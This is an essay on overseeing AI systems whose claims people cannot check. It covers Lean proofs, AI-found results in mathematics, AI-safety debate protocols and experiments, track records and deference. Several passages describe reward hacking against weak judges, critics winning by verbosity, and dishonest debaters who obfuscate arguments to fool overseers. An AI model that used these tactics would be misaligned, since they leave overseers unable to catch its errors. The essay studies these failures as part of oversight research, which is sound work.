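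The checker in these examples lacks computing power, but she can state the claim, and she knows that relabelling a graph doesn't turn it into a different one. An overseer could try the same game with districts by secretly picking the record of a gloobish district or of another one, disguising it, and asking the system which kind it was. But a good disguise would change everything except what makes a district gloobish, and she doesn't know what that is. If she removed only the name, the system could recognise district 14 by its rainfall and repeat its earlier answer. If she changed the rainfall too, she might change whether the record describes a gloobish district.

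### How Lean checks a proof

When a claim contains an unfamiliar word, mathematicians can make the claim checkable by defining the word. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that Lean translates whatever he types down to the basic axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows.

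A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof, however complicated or untrustworthy the person or system that wrote it. Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's has had one that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. People can guard against such bugs by exporting a proof and checking it with kernels that other programmers wrote independently in other languages.

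A proof also covers cases that nobody has tested. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a program for compressing files, into Lean, then proved the code correct for every possible input. By contrast, two systems that agreed on 300 random districts could still disagree about nearly 1% of the rest.

Definitions in Lean unfold into simpler ones. To find out what "17 is prime" means, a reader could go through these steps:

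- A number is prime if it is greater than 1 and only 1 and itself divide it.
- One number divides another if multiplying it by some whole number gives the other.
- Multiplication is repeated addition.
- Addition is repeated counting.
- A natural number is either 0 or the next number after a natural number.

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone has to read the statement to check that it is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

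That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. Suppose someone meant to exclude zero with the condition "*a* > 0" but typed "*a* < 0". No natural number is below 0, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it under the name Fermat's Last Theorem.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.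 He considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. If a programmer had defined one of the groups incorrectly, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem impossible to prove. But this reasoning works only for a theorem that people already believe and that most mistakes in its statement would make false.

Sometimes the file contains the wrong theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have been misled.

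### Too long to hold in mind

Suppose an AI system defines a "brindled" number in 5,600 lines of Lean and proves that every brindled number is even. A mathematician might not be able to keep the definition in mind, or to tell whether 38 is brindled without a computer. But she could look up any line, trace it back to things like counting, and divide the work among colleagues. She can therefore express the claim that every brindled number is even, just as the two-million-clause definition of "gloobish" could be stated even though it was too long to read.

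Such a definition could still be impractical to unfold completely. If each of 50 definitions uses the one before it twice, the last contains 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, copies of the first. Mathematicians avoid this by getting used to one definition before moving on to the next, much as people multiply without thinking about counting. An overseer who hadn't got used to any of the definitions could express the claim but wouldn't understand it.

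The definition might also differ from the concept the system used. A system could find a theorem by noticing a resemblance between problems, never write the resemblance down, and prove the theorem in standard terms. Lean would verify the proof without revealing the resemblance. The argument also shows only that concepts with definitions in Lean are expressible, and some concepts a machine uses may be impossible to define there.

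### A short claim with a new proof

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given *n* true-or-false statements and a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. As of August, the best general method listed in *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 statements, that reduces roughly 10³⁰ steps to 4 × 10¹¹. The hypothesis was that no method could lower the base past some limit greater than 1.

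In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI gave the same date for its own proof and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. For any base c above 1, however close to 1, the new method takes fewer than c^n steps once the number of variables n is large enough.

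The Lean version of OpenAI's result has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, but it is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. A bound of 1.01ⁿ would have been a very large improvement, but it would not have refuted the hypothesis. Anyone who wants to know which bound the computer has verified has to read the theorem's statement, but not its proof.

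Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, organised an outside review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. They asked OpenAI for its raw data and warned people not to treat their involvement as certification. Fortnow records in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Impagliazzo was still disappointed. He told AFP, in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thinking. In his view, the thinking behind a solution is often worth more than the solution. A simpler proof gives people something to learn from, but it may have little to do with how the machine found the first one.

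### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers, and the places where it equals 0 determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In words, the statement in Mathlib is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The number 1 appears in the statement because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns it a value there.

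People had written this statement before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen its wording to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that included the statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Volunteers then put it in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement.

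Checking the steps took about a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that those theorems depend on. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This matters because separately written kernels could all share a flaw in Lean's logic.

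HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis followed from the proof. Tests like this help catch mistaken definitions, because if a file defined the zeta function incorrectly, its familiar consequences would probably not follow.

So within a day people had excellent reason to believe the theorem, though they barely understood why it was true. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that he warned his own account of them "might make zero sense".

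He also described the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had cut the code by more than 99%. Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language went more slowly. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one of the necessary bounds unproved.

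| Date in 2026 | Work | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Nothing |
| November 22 | Second draft of Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| November 25 | Lean proof by Sernau, colleagues and Claude | About 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| December 2 | Holtz's derivation | Short | One arithmetic bound |

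Two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also appeared within about ten days. But AI did much of the writing, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that no independent human reviewer had yet checked them in full. An account in ordinary language is easier to read than Lean code, but no kernel checks it for mistakes.

### Papers that their authors don't understand

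STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules in response to this kind of work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. In November the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as usual.

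A video tests whether an author understands a result, not whether the result is true. A conference has good reason to care about both, since people who understand a proof can teach it, adapt it and notice where else it applies. An overseer may need to know only whether the result is true. The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample to Bodkin and colleagues' claim that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. The people who certified the proof understood what it proved and had good reason to trust the checkers, so their approval meant something even though none of them could have explained its reasoning.

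### What a proof about district 14 would need

The overseer might hope to check the claim about district 14 in the same way. The system could write a test *T* in Lean that takes a district's record and returns true or false. *T* could even be the system's own calculation, since a neural network only does arithmetic, though with billions of numbers. Lean could then verify that district 14's record passes *T*.

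This would be a theorem about a record. Getting from there to the district takes further premises:

1. The record describes district 14 accurately.
2. Every district whose accurate record passes *T* is gloobish.
3. The record of district 14 passes *T*.
4. Therefore, district 14 is gloobish.

Lean can prove the third line and confirm that the fourth follows from the other three, but it has to take the first two as assumptions. If a hospital recorded its deaths under the wrong district, the first line is false, but Lean will still accept the argument.

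The second premise links the new word to something people can observe. The overseer could make it true by defining "gloobish" as "has an accurate record that passes *T*". But if *T* is the system's own calculation, this is almost the same as defining the word as "makes the red light flash", which would again leave her with nothing to check. If she left "gloobish" undefined, Lean would treat it as a bare symbol, and the proof would work for any property that satisfied the premises, much as being on a list was enough to satisfy the Ramsey sentence.

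Mathematicians sometimes add assumptions too. On November 29, Axiom's mathematicians announced an extension of the Riemann result to a wider family of functions. Its Lean proof takes three results from outside the file as axioms. Somebody has to check that these axioms match the published theorems they are supposed to state, but other mathematicians have at least proved those theorems. By contrast, no published theorem could establish that districts which pass *T* are gloobish.

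Formalising the argument would still save the overseer a lot of work, because Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on. If the system's case for buying filters took 40,000 lines and rested on 12 premises, Lean's kernel could check the lines while she concentrated on the premises. She would first need to know that the 12 were consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction, and she might not notice a contradiction that involved an unfamiliar word. The system could show that they were consistent by describing an imaginary set of districts in which all 12 were true, and Lean could check this too.

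Some of the premises would be in words she understood. A laboratory could test a premise such as "the filters remove 90% of the nitrate" in an afternoon. She could also replace the premise that links *T* to gloobishness with one that links *T* directly to early deaths, as she did with the red light, and check the new premise against death records. For any premise that still contained "gloobish", she would need some other reason to believe the system.

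## Using debate and track records to decide how much to believe

An overseer who can't check a premise herself could ask a second AI system to attack it. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker system, decides which of them wins. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training systems this way when their work is too hard for people to judge directly. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

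### How a debate narrows a dispute

Suppose a traveller asks two systems where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can check both points, even if they hadn't thought of either. Each system picks the one objection it expects to be hardest to answer, so the two don't need to compare every beach and hotel.

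Irving and colleagues show how far this can go with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a system claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test one number but doesn't want to test a hundred. She asks for a separate count for each half, and the system answers 15 for the numbers up to 50 and 11 for the rest. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and the system's opponent points to the second. The system then has to split that half too. After at most seven rounds, it is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 57 is prime, which the judge can check by dividing 57 by 3. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 rounds would be enough.

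The general argument treats the judge as a procedure *H* that answers yes or no. If *q* is the question, *x* the first system's statement and *y* its opponent's reply, the first system can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

There is some statement that makes the judge answer yes whatever the reply. A judge working alone can settle only the questions she has time to answer. If a system shows her a solution, she can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. With more replies, she can settle harder questions. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, as interactive proofs can. Debate replaces the random questions that a checker asks in such a proof with an opponent who knows where to look.

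Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since people aren't fixed procedures and real systems don't play perfectly. They also consider judges who don't know the debaters' words. If both debaters accept three statements about "forgetful functors" and disagree about a fourth, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is may still be able to see that the fourth follows from the others. But Irving and colleagues doubt that this will work for concepts that people can't handle by mechanical rules.

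They also note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. A debate about district 14 could end the same way if it narrows to whether any district with a certain pattern in its records is gloobish, because the overseer may have no way to break that question into parts she can check.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting game works only if the opponent can tell which half contains the error. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people, many about physics problems, in which the opponent often could not locate the error. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where.

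Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one, for any choice of *X*, could find the factors, and nobody knows a quick way to do that. The honest debater has to guess again each time the ranges are split further.

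In this case the judge might notice that searching for factors is much harder than running the test, but the physics arguments gave no such clue. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can always reply that there is probably a mistake in it somewhere. Whichever side is lying, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct.

This is likely to happen when the judge lacks the expert's concepts. Barnes and Christiano point out that an argument that is short when it uses those concepts can become enormously long when the expert has to rewrite it for someone without them. The expert may also trust the concepts from experience and have no argument for them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI, saying that a computation can be short for the system while the version people could judge is too long for the system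 to write out. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) lets an honest debater win with a reasonable amount of computing, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the short debate but changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how probable each smaller claim is instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, its reward increases with the size of the error.

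Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that one of the ten is false, so the argument fails. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate for it was only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the error again among ten smaller claims, the next estimate will be off by about one point. So the prover gains very little by hiding the error.

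Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover's reward down with only moderately more computing than the prover uses. An honest prover can also win, on two conditions. It must know the answer to every smaller claim it makes, and its argument must be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

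If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies find it works has a *ρ* of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a *ρ* of 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With five splits, that is 1/4,096 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when *ρ* is 10. The protocol may therefore reject correct arguments that have a high *ρ*. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and a later version corrects the error.

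Every debate of this kind also ends with a question that a person answers, and the theorem treats the answer as true. This is reasonable for "Does this test of the software pass?", but the overseer cannot give such an answer about gloobishness.

### What judges lacked in the experiments

The overseer lacks a concept, which is different from lacking information, like a judge who hasn't read a contract, or lacking skill, like a judge who has read it but can't do the sums. Most experiments on debate have tested judges who lacked information, usually because the researchers withheld a text.

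Irving and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters, one of them honest, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and neither could lie about a pixel. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage the debaters were arguing about. Kenton and colleagues (2024) showed judges the whole problem, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller and less consistent benefits. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest from this contrast that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking it better.

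In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them trusted mainstream science on the subject and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited scientific sources. Other sessions used a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side, which didn't help overall. When a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time.

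*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate helped people, but its effect on AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

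Elasky and colleagues had smaller AI models judge a larger model's answers, which were either computer programs or solutions to visual puzzles. The judges saw the full problem, and in some trials a critic also stated whether it agreed with the answer. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just noting them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

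Debate can also be used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. But when there was no word limit, critics learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

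| Experiment | Judge | What the judge mainly lacked | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | Information | Correct verdicts rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Information | Correct verdicts rose from 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Information | Correct verdicts rose from 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Smaller AI models | Skill | A combined accuracy score rose 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, with no benefit in two |
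| Kenton and colleagues | Smaller AI model | Skill | The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic |

Random guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so 57.6% is not a high score. Carro and colleagues' judges also began below 50%, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Of the topics in these experiments, mirror life is the closest to a concept people lack, but the debaters could explain it in one sentence because people already have the concepts it combines.

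Judges who lack information can also be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people tried to name the culprits in detective stories they hadn't read, after following debates between two AI systems. Rewriting one side's arguments, for example by adding jargon or making them longer, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The estimate for jargon alone was 7.2 points, which could be due to chance. The study used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may have less effect. Still, "gloobish" sounds like a technical term, and the overseer can't tell whether a system is using it to inform or impress her.

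### When a debater can make a difference visible

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states a simple limit on every judge. Let *P*(*s*) be what a judge perceives when she is shown case *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be her verdict, which she works out from what she perceives. Then

if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′), then *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*′)

Suppose district 14 is gloobish and district 15 isn't, but their records look alike to the overseer in every respect she notices. Any method she uses to judge the records one at a time will give both districts the same verdict, because its input is the same for both, so she will be wrong about one of them. Thinking for longer will help only if it leads her to notice something new.

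A debater can help a judge by changing what the judge perceives. Two photographs may look identical until someone lays them side by side or points to a missing button. Mahran notes that showing two cases together creates a third case, in which a judge may see a difference that she couldn't see when looking at each one separately.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who can verify individual features of the world once a debater points to them. Each debater may reveal *N* features. If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, an honest debater can reveal them all and the correct answer wins. If it depends on even one more, the debate can end in the worst possible error. Suppose a building is safe only if all 50 of its bolts are sound. An honest debater would have to show the judge all 50, while an opponent who falsely calls the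 building unsafe only has to avoid pointing to any of them.

The judge in this model also knows how the answer depends on the features, as someone inspecting the building knows that a broken bolt makes it unsafe. The overseer doesn't know what makes a district gloobish. A debater could tell her that district 14 had 31 millimetres of rain in the twelfth week of the year and district 15 had 13, and she could look this up. She could then tell the records apart, but she still wouldn't know which rainfall figure, if either, makes a district gloobish.

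When a debater points out a difference the overseer had not seen, it is useful evidence only if she can check it and has some reason to connect it with the claim. A consequence stated in familiar terms can supply that connection. If one system says that filters will lengthen lives in district 14 but not in district 15, and its opponent denies this, a trial of filters in both districts would give evidence about who is right. The overseer can also observe the systems' bare assertions, but these help only if the systems are more likely to call a district gloobish when it is than when it isn't, which is what she hoped the debate would show.

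Mahran also works out when an extra observer helps. Several observers together can tell two cases apart if at least one of them can, so a new observer helps only if it can distinguish two cases that none of the existing ones can. Suppose a water test finds high nitrate in districts 14 and 15 and low nitrate in 16 and 17, while a survey finds old water mains in 14 and 16 and new ones in 15 and 17. Together, the test and the survey distinguish all four districts, so a third observer that only separates district 14 from the rest adds nothing.

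By this standard, a second copy of the system that perceives exactly what the first does would also add nothing, however often the two agreed. The Norwegian laboratory's system might add something if it had learned to make different distinctions, but a system can tell cases apart without judging them correctly. The red light already lets the overseer tell district 14 from district 15, but she still doesn't know whether the difference between them is gloobishness.

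### What a track record supports

The overseer could instead ask how often the system has been right. Suppose she has checked 200 familiar-term consequences of its claims and 190 of them held. If she began by treating every level of accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the next similar consequence will hold is

(190 + 1) ÷ (200 + 2) ≈ 94.6%

The word "similar" matters because, if the system chose which consequences to offer, it may have offered easy ones. The number would also mean little if most of the consequences were ones anyone could have predicted, such as infant deaths not doubling within a month.

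"District 14 is gloobish" is not a similar claim, because she can't check it. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is as accurate on claims like this as on the ones she has checked, and a 20% chance that it is right only half the time. The probability that the claim is true then falls to

0.8 × 94.6% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 86%

Checking more consequences would barely change this. With 1,900 correct out of 2,000, the answer is still about 86%, and even a perfect record on a million consequences could not raise it above 90%. Both her hypotheses about the uncheckable claims predict the same results on the checkable ones, so those results give her no reason to favour either, and the 20% does not change. Developers trying to tell apart Christiano and colleagues' two reporters faced the same problem.

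She can reduce the doubt by checking the system's record on claims that nobody could check when it made them but that later became checkable, perhaps because a laboratory invented a new test. Suppose the system was right about nine of ten such claims. A system with 95% accuracy is about 32 times as likely to get that result as one with 50% accuracy, so her doubt about claims of this kind would fall from 20% to less than 1%. But claims that become checkable may differ from those that never do, and the system might have anticipated the test.

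The 20% is only her judgement. If she made it 5%, the probability for district 14 would be about 92%, and if she made it 50%, about 72%. Before acting, she should check whether a change of this size would alter the decision.

### Deferring to experts and to machines

Some philosophers think that a person who recognises a better judge should let that judge's verdict replace her own reasons for and against a claim. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls this view preemptionism. The argument for it is that someone who mixes her own opinion with that of a more accurate source risks ending up less accurate than the source.

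Lange thinks that this is especially risky with AI. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know, and a system that gives no reasons leaves them with nothing to put in place of their own. Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is a strong reason that a person adds to the others she has. She should normally defer, but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of these circumstances:

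- The claim falls outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Suppose the system is right about 95% of ordinary yes-or-no questions and the overseer about 60%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

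(0.95 × 0.4) ÷ (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 93%

When she and the system agree, the chance that the system is right is about 97%. She should side with the system whether or not they agree, so considering her own opinion doesn't make her less accurate if she weighs it correctly, and it gives her a better idea of how confident to be. Preemptionists are right that people often give their own opinions too much weight. But their rule would have her disregard her own judgment even the one time she knows that a flood ruined the samples before the system received the results.

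For "District 14 is gloobish", she has no direct opinion to add, so the two views differ less. Lange's first exception matters more. If "validated" means that people have checked claims of the same kind, she should withhold or reconsider deference on every claim about which districts are gloobish. If the validated area is "the health of these districts", the exception doesn't apply. Her 20% doubt expresses the same worry without requiring her to decide how broad the validated area is. But someone with no basis for choosing 20% over 50% may do better to withhold deference than to calculate with a made-up number.

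The political philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can assess this from its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that they must still be able to evaluate its performance independently, and expects this to become difficult if an AI system is vastly more capable than the people it governs. The agency can evaluate the system independently as long as doctors and registrars record deaths without the system's help. If the system also took over the registry, its track record would partly be its own account of its performance.

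### Possibilities nobody has described

An overseer may also need to allow for causes that neither she nor the system has mentioned. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine this problem in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). A person can't list what she is unaware of, but she can learn to recognise when she is likely to have missed something. For example, an engineer building a new kind of bridge leaves a margin for failures no one has thought of.

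Suppose the agency has investigated 50 unexplained rises in deaths, and 8 had a cause that wasn't on the first list of possible causes. The overseer might then reserve a probability of about 16% for "a cause nobody here has thought of". When the system reports that the cause is gloobishness, she has a name for one such possibility, though she still can't describe it. She should move some of that 16% to gloobishness, and add more from the familiar causes if she has good reason to trust the system.

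Some economists and philosophers have proposed that becoming aware of a new possibility shouldn't change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. If nitrate seemed three times as likely as smoking, it should still seem so after she hears of gloobishness. In separate work, Steele and Stefánsson argue that this isn't always right. Suppose she suspected nitrate because of a water test, and she realises for the first time that a cleaning fluid could produce the same reading. She hasn't learned that it did, but the test is now weaker evidence of nitrate, so smoking should seem more likely by comparison.

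Gloobishness could have the same effect. If it might raise both nitrate levels and deaths, then their rising together is weaker evidence that nitrate causes the deaths. To adjust for this, she would need to know roughly what gloobishness could do, and the system would have to describe this in familiar terms.

### Degrees of belief in a sentence one can only name

The calculation gave "District 14 is gloobish" a probability of 86%, although the overseer doesn't understand the sentence. People can have degrees of belief in claims they can only name. For example, the courier with the sealed letter can be 90% confident that its first line is true, because the sender is honest.

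They have to fit together, however. If the overseer is 86% confident that district 14 is gloobish, she should be at least that confident that some district is. Consequences in familiar terms can show that her number is too high. Suppose district 14 doesn't filter its water, and she is 95% sure of the system's rule that any such district loses at least two years of life expectancy if it is gloobish. Demographers who have never used the system give a 70% chance that district 14 will lose that much. If she accepts their figure, the claim and the rule can't both be true with a probability above 70%, and the rule is false with a probability of only 5%. So her confidence that the district is gloobish should be at most

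70% + 5% = 75%

She can't keep all these numbers, so she has to lower the 86% or trust the rule or the demographers less. This lets her use evidence about the district, and not only about the system, to correct her belief in a sentence she doesn't understand.

If the system had only named its claim "Bob", she could still start with 86%, but she would have nothing to compare that number with until the system listed what followed from Bob.

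She must also allow for the possibility that "gloobish" refers to nothing. A sentence about the phlogiston in a lump of coal isn't true, but it would be misleading to call its opposite true. So she might give an 80% probability to the district being gloobish, 12% to it not being gloobish, and 8% to the word referring to nothing.

Even then, she would miss some conflicts. Suppose the system again calls district 14 both gloobish and trelline, and she gives each report 86%. If nothing can be both, the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but hers add up to 172%. Mathematicians can similarly be confident of two unproved conjectures that turn out to conflict, but unlike her, they understand both claims and can look for the conflict themselves.

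## Judging whether the fact matters

If district 14 really is gloobish and gloobishness kills people, the overseer knows why it matters, because she already cares about early deaths. But the system might report a fact that affects nothing she cares about so far. Suppose it says that fitting filters would make the district trelline, another of its own words, and that this would be very bad. Nobody would die sooner, fall ill or notice any change. The overseer could be sure that the district would become trelline and still not know whether to mind.

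A four-year-old is in a similar position when she hears that her uncle has plagiarised a book. She can ask whether anybody got hurt or lost money, and if nobody ever finds out, the answer may be no. Most adults would still think he had done something wrong. The child will learn what plagiarism is in a few years and probably agree. The overseer may never learn what "trelline" means, so she needs some other way to decide how much it should count.

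### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have got humans to work for them and asks what arrangement would satisfy the ants. The humans have to do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. Conitzer describes the results in short memoirs by people living under different rules. In four of them, a disease spreads through the colonies.

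| What the humans may do | What happens when the disease comes |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They have no theory of disease and don't know what is killing the ants |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only with the same tasks as before | They identify a fungus but do nothing about it, and many colonies collapse |
| Study freely and inform the ants, but never intervene | They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infection |
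| Act on what they learn, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |

Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In one memoir, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony and are free to pursue it however they like. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and spear them, but some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about AI, in which people could have anticipated the mistake, such as one where a system turns everything into paperclips.

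In another memoir, the humans are allowed to do anything that doesn't change the ants' sacred things, such as the ant hill. They cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and the ageing of the sun. The ants are safe, but they can never leave Earth, even if they would have liked to live in slightly different hills on other planets.

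In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and the ants can't settle it. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would have to be quite different from ants. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

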